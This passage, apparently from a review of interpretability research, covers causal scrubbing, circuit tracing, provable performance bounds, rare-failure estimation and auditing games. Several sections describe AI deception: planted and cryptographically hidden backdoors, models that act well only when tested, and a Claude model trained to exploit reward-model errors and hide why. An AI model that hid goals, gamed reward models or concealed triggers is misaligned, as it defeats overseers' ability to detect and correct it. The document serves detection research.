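Causal scrubbing tests an entire explanation at once by making every swap that the explanation permits. Researchers first write the explanation as a diagram that assigns each important part of the network a property of the input. In an example from Redwood Research, a network receives three numbers and must answer "yes" if either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines their answers, and part C is irrelevant.

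Suppose the test starts from the input (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "yes". One run goes like this:

1. Start at the output and work backwards. D should hold "yes", so pick a random input for which D should also hold "yes", such as (8, 0, 4).
2. For that new input, A should hold "yes" and B "no". To supply A, pick a random input whose first number is above 3, such as (9, 1, 2). To supply B, pick one whose second number is not above 3, such as (2, 3, 8).
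3. A should depend only on the first number, so keep the 9 and take the other two numbers from another random input. Do the same for B, keeping only the second number, 3.
4. Take C's activation from a random input too.
5. Calculate D from these activations of A, B and C, and compare the network's answer with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

No single input would produce this mixture of activations, but if the explanation is right, the network should still answer "yes". The researchers repeat this many times and compare the average loss with the original network's.

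Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. The researchers' existing explanation was that two attention heads check that the string starts with an open bracket and has equal numbers of open and closed brackets, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. A version that detailed how the first two heads work scored 88 per cent, and one that detailed the third scored 84 per cent. A version that detailed all three, and combined activations from up to 51 inputs in one run, scored 72 per cent.

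The researchers also tested the standard account of induction, in which a model continues a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. If a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and "Aunt" comes up again, an induction head finds the word that followed "Aunt" the first time and predicts "Sally". In a two-layer model, this simple account scored only 35 per cent. The researchers raised the score to 86 per cent by expanding the account so that the head could match three consecutive tokens instead of one and information could flow along more paths. Each part of the simple account was plausible, and nobody had seen how much the account left out until the parts were tested together.

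### What "loss recovered" means

The percentages are shares of loss recovered. They place the network's loss under the test on a scale between its normal loss and a much worse baseline:

Loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss under the test) ÷ (baseline loss − normal loss)

The percentage of loss recovered depends on the chosen baseline. Suppose the normal loss is 2, the baseline is 6 and the loss under the test is 2.6. The loss recovered is (6 − 2.6) ÷ (6 − 2), or 85 per cent. With a baseline of 10, the same explanation would score (10 − 2.6) ÷ (10 − 2), or 92.5 per cent. For the bracket model, Redwood Research's baseline was the loss after randomly shuffling the right answers.

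Researchers can also get a high score easily by giving a very unspecific explanation. If they declare that every detail of the input matters, causal scrubbing permits no real swaps, so the loss does not change and the score is 100 per cent. Making the explanation more specific permits more swaps, which can lower the score, as happened with the bracket model. The version that scored 72 per cent was more specific than the one that scored 88 per cent, so its lower score does not make it a worse explanation.

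For safety, the most serious weakness is that loss, like accuracy, is an average and can hide a rare error, even a very large one. Suppose an explanation is exactly right except on one input in ten million, where it is wrong by 10 units of loss, equivalent to making the right token about 22,000 times less likely. This error raises the average loss by only 10 ÷ 10,000,000, or one millionth of a unit. With a normal loss of 2 and a baseline of 6, the loss recovered would be 99.999975 per cent. In practice the researchers would probably measure exactly 100 per cent, because a million random inputs have only about a one in ten chance of including one where the explanation is wrong.

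A few months after causal scrubbing was published, a co-author commented that they most regretted thinking they knew how to interpret its scores: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score of 95 per cent would have felt to them like evidence that an explanation was basically correct, but a lower score might mean either that it was mostly right and missed some minor factors or that it was too incomplete to be useful. ARC's proposed measure, surprise accounting, sets a threshold for completeness, but so far ARC can apply it only to tiny networks.

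### How much of a frontier model people have traced

Anthropic's 2025 circuit tracing work gives some measurements of how far people can follow the computation in a commercial language model. Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model, a copy of the original that keeps the attention layers but replaces the MLP neurons with dictionary features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones, so a single feature can represent a concept that the original model repeats from layer to layer. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had up to 30 million features.

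On an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original for 50 per cent of test prompts. The researchers excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident, so the replacement would presumably agree more often on ordinary text. Small errors in the replacement's early layers grew as they passed through later ones.

To study one prompt, the researchers correct the replacement by adding back whatever the features failed to reproduce. If a layer's real output is 10 and the features give 7, an "error node" supplies the missing 3. They also keep the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their original values. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the original model's output, but this match is no evidence for the explanation, because the correction would produce it however poor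 the features were.

A better measure is how much of the calculation runs through features and how much through error nodes, which nobody can interpret. In an example from the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report that features or input tokens supplied 80 per cent of the influence arriving at the important points in the calculation, but only 61 per cent of the influence on the output came from the prompt along paths with no error nodes. The second figure is lower because a single error node rules out the whole path. The full diagram, called an attribution graph, can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and about a fifth of what the graph explained.

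They also tested whether disturbing the same feature in the replacement and the original had the same effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries matched the original's output better but were worse at predicting how large these effects would be, so a dictionary can score better on output while becoming a less reliable guide to the mechanism.

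Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They chose the prompts and judged what was satisfying. The figure is a share of prompts, not of the model's computation, and they say that even their successful explanations captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Many of the failures came from attention. When the model completed a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph showed that "Sally" came from earlier in the text but not why the model had attended to that part. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945 but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Four months later, Anthropic published a way to add attention to the graphs. Error nodes caused other failures. When a user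 disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Unusual inputs like this one matter most to anyone looking for hidden behaviour.

The one-quarter figure dates from March 2025. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that by December 2026 the team had largely moved from explaining whole models to more immediate safety work.

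### Replacing activations with words

An accurate written description of a neuron should contain enough information to replace it. To test this, researchers give an AI model the description and a passage of text, ask it to predict the neuron's activation at each token, and put the predictions into the network in place of the real values. Goodfire's descriptions undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage in such a test, which is evidence that they summarise single neurons well on the text used. The network might still fail if descriptions replaced all its neurons at once, because the errors could add up.

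*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for describing all the activations at one point in a model together. One language model turns the activations into a short text, and a second tries to rebuild them from that text alone. The researchers train both models to make the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals. On three Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.6, the texts accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. This figure for a frontier model is newer than the quarter-of-prompts figure, but it covers only the information present at one layer, not how the model computed it.

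The two models might have developed a private code that only looked like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The activations rebuilt from the altered texts were nearly as good as those rebuilt from the originals. The researchers also tested whether the content of the texts had any effect on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt the activations and nudged the model in the corresponding direction. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time.

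Even when the reconstruction was good, the descriptions often contained false claims about the text the model was reading, such as quotations that were not in it. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training while the reconstruction improved. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes, and trusting a specific claim more if it recurs over several tokens. They use the descriptions to suggest explanations, which they then check by other methods.

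### Parts that compensate for each other

An ablation can mislead researchers because of self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for the removed part. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that normally supply the name in GPT-2 small, backup heads took over.

Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the score of the right answer. When researchers remove it, a later head that normally adds nothing starts to add 2.5, so the score falls by only 0.5. They may conclude that the first head hardly matters, although it normally supplies all 3 points. They can measure its direct effect by holding the later head at its original activation, but only if they already know about the later head. Removing parts two at a time would reveal it, but a network with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, and a third part might compensate when the first two are removed.

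Causal scrubbing can also fail to detect an omission when the missing parts cancel out. Suppose a known circuit adds 5 to the right answer, while one missed part adds 2 and another subtracts 2. Scrubbing away both missed parts leaves the total at 5, so an explanation that omits them gets a perfect score. Redwood Research describes a similar case, in which a network follows a rule of thumb and has other circuits that suppress the rule where it does not apply. On data where the rule always applies, those circuits only hurt performance, so an explanation that ignores them scores better than it should. Redwood suggests letting an opponent add detail to an explanation wherever this would change the score most. The opponent could then expose the missed part that adds 2 by including it without the part that cancels it.

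### Explanations that hold only on the data

Causal scrubbing can make a swap only if the data contain a suitable input to swap with. If researchers believe that a rare combination of names triggers some behaviour, and the combination occurs only once in the data, they cannot test the idea this way. The method also cannot separate two properties that always occur together in the data. If every French passage has accented letters, an explanation that mistakes an accent detector for a French detector will pass the test.

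Ameisen and colleagues saw how easily a feature can be mislabelled when they studied addition, where they could check a feature on every possible sum instead of on examples from a text collection. They had labelled one feature as detecting sums that end in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which is only one way to get such a sum. They expected to make more mistakes like this in areas such as refusing requests, where nobody can list all the cases.

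Testing explanations on a wider range of data would catch some of these errors. In a post, testingthewaters proposes trying them on gibberish, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, attempts to get round its safety training, and the odd tokens known to make models malfunction. As a minimum standard, testingthewaters suggests that an explanation should help people predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. Passing these tests would make an explanation more credible, but someone still has to think of the kinds of text to include.

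### Descriptions that are too vague to fail

A description can also pass because it is too broad to exclude much. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, in general, broad claims were true more often than specific ones. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 read a passage about Korean historical records, a claim that the text concerned Korean history was likely to be right, while a claim that the text named a particular chronicle could easily be wrong. But a broad claim is also true of many other passages, so it gives less information about the activations being described.

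Labels for single features have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues had labelled many features "say X" because they make the model produce a certain word. They then wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each feature that seemed to mean "say 'during'" was active in only some of the contexts where the model produces that word. Researchers can guard against this by also checking for cases where, according to the description, the feature should be active but isn't. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduces five ways to score descriptions automatically, since a person could not check millions of them by hand.

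### When the strongest tests give zero

Gao, in his defence of ambitious interpretability, wrote that every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. He thinks the field can still make progress by passing harder and harder tests. His team's sparse circuits passed a somewhat stricter test than Wang and colleagues' 2022 circuit had. The team ablated everything outside the circuit using averages over all the training data, whereas Wang and colleagues used averages over examples of the task. Gao worries more about incentives, since researchers who adopt a stricter test may work much harder for results that look no more impressive.

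Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, thought the method had not caught on partly because it gives explanations low scores, and that the explanations deserve them. In his view, nobody has ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that was not a toy. Another commenter replied that causal scrubbing had been useful on small models, and that the explanation of modular addition had held up quite well under it. Redwood Research gave up interpretability within months of publishing the method, and Shlegeris now recommends judging work on a model's internals by how well it performs a practical task.

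## Arguing that no hidden unsafe behaviour remains

Even an explanation that passes every practical test does not fully establish that a system is safe. Testing can prove that a system has a fault by finding one harmful output, but it cannot prove that the next output will be harmless. Test results can still put an upper bound on how often the system fails, and an argument from a model's internals is worth making only if it improves on that bound.

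### What clean tests establish

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, and investigators test it on n inputs chosen at random. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean tests, investigators can exclude a failure rate above about 0.3 per cent. To exclude a rate above one in a billion, they need about three billion clean tests. Failures that rare still matter because people query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They add that models choose their words partly at random, so testers can miss a harmful answer even to a prompt they have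 already tried.

The bound applies only to inputs like the ones in the tests. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. That model would pass three billion tests if none of them indicated that year. Testers can search for inputs that cause bad behaviour instead of choosing inputs at random, but a failed search does not show that none exist. Researchers have tried to improve on testing by listing a model's features, proving theorems about its weights, and estimating the probability of failures they have never observed.

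### Listing every feature

Enumerative safety means listing every feature of a model and checking that none is unsafe. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic argued for it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) as a way to gain confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. With a full list of features, researchers could make claims about all of them, and so might rule out certain kinds of circuit. They might also notice dangers that nobody had thought to look for. Superposition prevents researchers from making this list just by going through the neurons, because the features overlap.

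Elhage and colleagues thought that even a safe model would probably have features for deception. A model needs to represent deception to understand a novel or recognise a fraud. They suggested claiming instead that these features take no part in certain circuits. To check that claim, an inspector would need to know how the features connect as well as what they are.

Dictionaries of features have missed even ordinary concepts, and features for rare disasters are harder to find. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that a sparse autoencoder learns from sample text, which is unlikely to contain an input that causes a catastrophe. If a trigger occurs in one passage in a trillion and the autoencoder learns from 10 billion passages, there is a 1 per cent chance that the trigger is among them. Even if researchers could calculate the autoencoder's error over all inputs, the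 error would still be an average. A feature for "lethality" might be vital for predicting disasters but almost useless for reconstructing ordinary activations, so training could leave it out. ARC considers it a major open question how to design a loss that would favour such features.

Even if every feature in a model is harmless, a combination of them could be harmful. For example, in a model that helps programmers, a feature for the year 2032 and a feature for insecure code are each harmless, but a circuit that makes the model write insecure code when the year is 2032 is a backdoor. A dictionary of a million features has about 500 billion pairs to check, and a trigger can involve more than two features. In a 2026 overview of its research, ARC observes that no single neuron can be deceptive, so checking neurons one at a time would clear every model. ARC wants parts that are simple and can't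 "conspire", a condition it makes more precise by requiring them to be independent.

Independence would let researchers draw conclusions about combinations without checking each one. ARC imagines a program that flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 quantities are all too large. If each is too large on one input in 100 and they vary independently, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>−40</sup>. If a single cause raises all 20, the probability could be as high as 1 in 100. Someone who had a perfect description of each quantity could not tell which figure was right without knowing how the quantities are related.

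### Proving that a model works

A proof cannot simply assume that parts are independent, which is one reason ARC considers proofs unworkable for large networks. But understanding a network might make a shorter proof possible. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers. They trained the models to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs.

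The researchers first worked out how the models do the task. The head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, then copies to the output whatever it attends to. If the largest two numbers are 41 and 40 and the others are much smaller, 41 gets about 77 per cent of the attention, so the model outputs 41. The copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly one sequence in 8,000.

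Each proof combines a calculation on a model's weights, which produces an accuracy figure, with a mathematical argument that the true accuracy is at least this high. The simplest calculation is to run the model on all 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the model, and each number added to the sequence would multiply the number of inputs by 64.

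Gross and colleagues used the model's structure to find a much shorter calculation. They proved that if a model of this kind is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences that combine them. They then had to check only the simple sequences. To shorten the proof further, they used their account of the attention head to check numbers in pairs and assumed the worst case for the other numbers in the sequence.

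| What the proof checks | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers, with a technique for reducing worst-case error | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs of numbers, without that technique | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantees get weaker because a proof has to assume the worst possible values for the parts of the model that nobody has explained, whereas an ablation would give them average or random values. A more faithful explanation leaves less of the model subject to these worst-case assumptions. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for models whose attention more closely followed the simple pattern they had described. The tightness of a proof can therefore be used to test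 an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this test for explanations obtained by any method.

The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is that small errors add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified the attention calculation as a whole, the error was small, but simplifying each of its matrices separately forced them to assume that the errors combined in the worst way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

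For example, suppose a layer adds up 1,000 errors, each of size 1. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 32. Without a reason for the cancellation, a proof must allow for a total of 1,000. If the same thing happens in three successive layers, the worst case is about 30,000 times the typical one. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. They suggest that researchers might have to settle for conclusions about what typically happens.

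Their proofs also concern average accuracy, which is a weak guarantee against hidden behaviour. A model with a guaranteed accuracy of 95.3 per cent could be wrong on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. The method works for any formally defined measure of performance, so in principle someone could use it to prove a limit on how often a model gives a particular dangerous output. But to rule out a backdoor with a single trigger, that limit would have to be below one input in 16.8 million. Of their proofs, only the one that checked every input was precise enough.

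### Estimating failures nobody has seen

ARC tries to predict how often a model will do something too rare to show up in samples, a problem it calls low probability estimation. In its motivating example, an AI assistant suggests engineering designs, and a second program, a catastrophe detector, checks whether each design would cause large-scale harm. Together they form one larger network that outputs yes or no, and the task is to estimate how often the output is yes.

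ARC hopes this would expose an assistant that behaves well only because it thinks it is being tested. Such an assistant would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity, even if no tester ever saw it happen, so its probability of suggesting something catastrophic would be higher than an honest assistant's. A rough estimate would be enough, because ARC expects honest systems almost never to produce anything as complex as a working doomsday device by accident.

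Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem experimentally in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They generated random inputs of several specified kinds for transformers with up to four layers, and tested methods for estimating how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. This was rare, with true probabilities ranging from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured these probabilities by running each model on about four billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method far less computation.

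Some of the methods used importance sampling, which tests inputs that produce the rare token more often than they would normally occur, then corrects the estimate for this oversampling. Suppose a model outputs the token if, and only if, the input starts with a certain word, which one input in a million does. If a sampler puts that word at the start of half its inputs, the model will output the token half the time. The word is now 500,000 times more common than normal, so the sampler weights each occurrence of the token by 1/500,000. The estimate is 0.5 × 1/500,000, or one in a million, which is correct.

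The other methods used activation extrapolation, which does not need an input that produces the token. The most successful one takes the activations just before the model's output and splits each into two parts, one that favours the rare token and one that contains everything else. It then pairs every first part with every second part. A thousand real inputs give a million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the real inputs did. But the method treats the two parts as independent, and some of the combinations may never occur in real activations.

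Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. This was a mixed result for ARC because importance sampling depends on finding a bad input, and ARC wanted methods that work when nobody can find one.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) argue that the scoring hid this weakness. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's score is infinite for an estimate of zero, so before scoring they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real safety check. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite and lets users decide how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it.

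They also developed a method that breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the rare token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If a tenth of the activations pass each of nine stages, the estimate is (1/10)<sup>9</sup>, or one in a billion. When the score treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the older extrapolation method on one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on two-layer models. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could score better because it tends to overestimate, so someone checking for catastrophes might prefer it.

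ARC has since applied its method for networks with random weights, which needs no samples, to rare events. Ordinary sampling with N samples is nearly useless for estimating probabilities well below 1/N. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with the same computing power, ARC's method sometimes came within 30 per cent of the true value for probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N. With the computing power for a million samples, this would mean estimating the probability of a one-in-100-million event fairly well. The method still relies on the weights being random.

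Part of the difficulty is that different layers of a network can perform related computations. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the next computes the same property again and checks that the two answers agree. The answers always agree, but a method that models each layer separately may treat them as two independent coin flips and conclude that they agree half the time. ARC uses this example to argue that estimating one layer at a time is fundamentally flawed, and that a good method would have to consider all the layers together.

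Any method also has limits. Suppose that a model misbehaves only when its input solves a logic puzzle with 100 conditions, and that a random input has a 7/8 chance of meeting each one. If the conditions are independent, the probability of misbehaviour is (7/8)<sup>100</sup>, or about 1.6 in a million. This is a sensible estimate for a puzzle chosen at random, but it could be far too low if training tended to produce puzzles with many solutions. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can determine, for every such puzzle, whether it has a solution. This is another reason for ARC's plan to follow the training process, since whatever selected the puzzle must have used information that an estimator could also use.

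### Backdoors that no inspector can find

Someone who controls the training can exploit this kind of difficulty. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants instructions for changing a few digits of their application so that the model always approves it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the company can make such a backdoor undetectable.

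The strength of the result depends on what the inspector can see. If the bank can only run the model and observe its answers, the company can plant a backdoor in any model with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but a computer can easily verify. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature and changes its answer if it finds one. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

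For some simple kinds of model, the backdoor stays hidden even if the bank has every weight, all the training data and the random numbers used in training. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data but secretly chooses random numbers that create a backdoor. Telling these numbers apart from ordinary random ones would mean solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for a method called random Fourier features and for a type of network with one hidden layer of random neurons, but not for transformers.

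This result limits the claim that people can, in principle, answer any question about a model from its weights. An interpretability method that could reliably find the backdoor in a reasonable time would also break the cryptography, so no such method can exist if the cryptographic assumptions are right.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so exact, because nobody is choosing the random numbers to hide a secret. ARC accepts this in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* but does not find it very reassuring. Trained networks are already hard to read even when nobody intends them to be, and ARC thinks a harmful behaviour could be obscured in this looser sense.

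A result from October 2026 reduces the concern about one common attack, in which someone slips examples into the training data to teach the model a secret rule. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that if training can teach a model to recognise triggers from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn the rule too, so an attacker cannot teach a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn.

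Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on whether the number in one position was large, the attacker's models followed it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy on new inputs, and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides did no better than guessing, although the attacker's models memorised most of their training examples. Kaneko does not count this as installing the rule, but a model that had memorised a list of secret triggers could still misbehave on them.

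An inspector looking for an unknown backdoor would not have labelled examples of its triggers. Kaneko treats getting them as a separate problem and tested one solution. In this experiment, a text triggered the backdoor if it contained every phrase in a secret set, and an existing search method examined the model to find likely phrases. With one or two phrases in the set, the examples it produced were as useful as correctly labelled ones. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed. The search also had an advantage because it was given the output that the backdoor would make the model produce.

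### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender could check whether each input activates a backdoor as it arrives, instead of certifying the model in advance. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested adding random noise to the input and combining the model's answers, which can drown out a trigger made of small changes. But the defender has to know roughly how large those changes are, and an attacker who knows about the noise can use larger ones.

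Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied the problem as a game:

1. The attacker picks an ordinary function that answers yes or no, and the kind of input it will receive.
2. Chance selects one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker makes an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on nearly all other inputs.
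4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could do no better than guess, because the attacker could pick two functions that differ on a single input and the defender could not tell which one was altered.

With a random trigger and unlimited computing power, the defender can usually win if the altered answers are rare enough. Suppose the two functions differ on one input in a billion. The defender trains a new model to imitate the suspect function on a million random inputs. There is about a 0.1 per cent chance that any of these has an altered answer, so the new model almost always learns the original behaviour. The defender repeats this several times and takes a majority vote of the new models on the input being checked. If the majority answer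 differs from the suspect function's, that input is probably the trigger.

This works only if the share of altered answers is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a class of functions can fit. For neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly the number of parameters. ARC thinks a deceptive model would probably meet this condition, because training would have exposed and removed more frequent misbehaviour.

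A defender with realistic computing power can still win if the functions belong to a class that is easy to learn. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, one defence takes no longer than running the tree once, provided all inputs are equally likely. But Christiano and colleagues also proved, again under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for general circuits. The attacker changes a function at one point and hides the change by scrambling the program. Neural networks are about as expressive as these circuits, so no efficient defence can work for every network.

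ARC is mainly interested in models that become deceptive during training, and it doubts that the voting defence would work on them. The defence relies on the trigger being random, but a deceptive model would decide when to act by reasoning about its situation. The newly trained models might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. ARC thinks it is more promising to record how a model was trained. In the game, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily spot the altered function, and a record of training might serve the same purpose as the key.

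### What the parameters leave open

Even a perfect estimate of how often the catastrophe detector raises an alarm would be only as good as the detector, which ARC does not yet know how to build. ARC would start with a weaker AI system that people trust and give it time to examine each proposed action, question the stronger system and run experiments. If the stronger system were much more capable, it might still propose harm that the weaker one could not recognise. The weaker system might also mistake harmless actions for catastrophes, and enough false alarms would hide the difference between an honest system and a deceptive one.

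ARC's methods need a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs or their effects on the world, but nobody has found a concise set of rules that captures morality. The score would also have to distinguish making the world better from persuading users that it is better. The personal overview of ARC's research calls this problem the most neglected part of the agenda.

The weights also do not show what inputs a model will receive. The overview notes that the only way to learn how often people ask for help with homework or relationships is to measure it. A deceptive system might even anticipate an opportunity that its testers do not know about. For example, it could wait for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to publish. Testers who cannot solve the puzzle cannot include the solution among their inputs, so their estimated probability of misbehaviour could be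 close to zero for a system that was certain to misbehave.

Long tasks make this harder. Wu and Hilton estimated the probability of a single token, but an AI agent may take thousands of steps, each depending on what it gets back from files, websites and people. The agent's parameters determine how it responds to each situation but not which situations arise, and those depend partly on its own earlier actions. If each step had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, a task with 10,000 steps would have about a 1 per cent chance. Harm can also come from a combination of steps that each look harmless, as when an agent copies passwords into a routine backup and later sends the backup to an outside address.

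## Testing investigators on models with planted faults

Nobody can yet prove that a large model has no hidden fault, but researchers can plant faults and measure how often investigators find them. They use the auditing game that Olah's team had practised on image classifiers, in which one team alters a model and another looks for the change. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, the tools should not have to "get lucky" to find a problem. One lucky discovery reveals little about what else the tools would miss. Repeated games give a success rate, because the team that planted each fault knows what it is and can check whether the investigators found it.

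### A model with a secret objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known auditing game played on a language model in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective involving reward models, which are AI models that imitate human ratings. Developers use a reward model to score a chatbot's answers during training, so the chatbot may learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

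The researchers invented 52 such errors. In one, reward models give high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even for an omelette. In another, they dislike advice to see a doctor. The training had two stages:

1. The model learned from synthetic documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study, which presented all 52 errors as established facts.
2. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of the errors in its answers and never to admit why.

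The researchers held back the other five errors as a check, and the model exploited errors it had not practised exploiting. Only the made-up study connects chocolate with doctors, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just 47 separate habits.

### How the four teams did

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Only three could search a representative sample of the training data, and the teams' access to the model also varied. After a period of open investigation, the organisers showed each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason.

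The three teams with training data found the answer, and the team without it failed. The fastest team found the crucial documents in 90 minutes of one researcher's time. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which sparse autoencoder features became active. One feature responded to passages about errors in reward models, and those passages came from the documents that listed all 52 errors.

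Teams also got clues without looking inside the model. When they started its answer with words that looked like private notes, the model sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models.

Anthropic was at first astonished that features could apparently reveal knowledge the model was concealing. But an ordinary search, which ranked the training documents by how close they were in meaning to the same sentence, found the documents equally well. The features did better on a harder problem. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, a search based on the recipe found only more recipes, but the active features included some for reward-model errors. Switching these features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add the chocolate.

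Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 20 to 99 per cent. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams. It also warns that there may be no small set of documents that explains a real fault.

### Automated investigators

People can play the same game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh each time, so researchers can run many games and see what difference each tool makes. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools solved Marks and colleagues' game 13 per cent of the time. It often fixed on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Success rates may be lower on new problems, because Anthropic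 also used this game to develop the agent.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the 2025 agents could win with an autoencoder trained on the altered model's own data, but failed with one whose training text left out the documents about the fictitious study. Someone looking for an unknown fault would not know which documents to include.

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave new agents natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions. They trained the autoencoders only on generic text, but the agents could still find the cause without access to the altered model's training data. In a typical success, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read a description of this as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders trained on generic text did not reliably help.

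The result has some limits. The network that wrote the descriptions started as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned about the fictitious study. Descriptions taken from a later layer mentioned individual errors but not reward models, so an investigator who chose that layer could have missed the common cause. The descriptions also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found.

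### Fifty-six altered models

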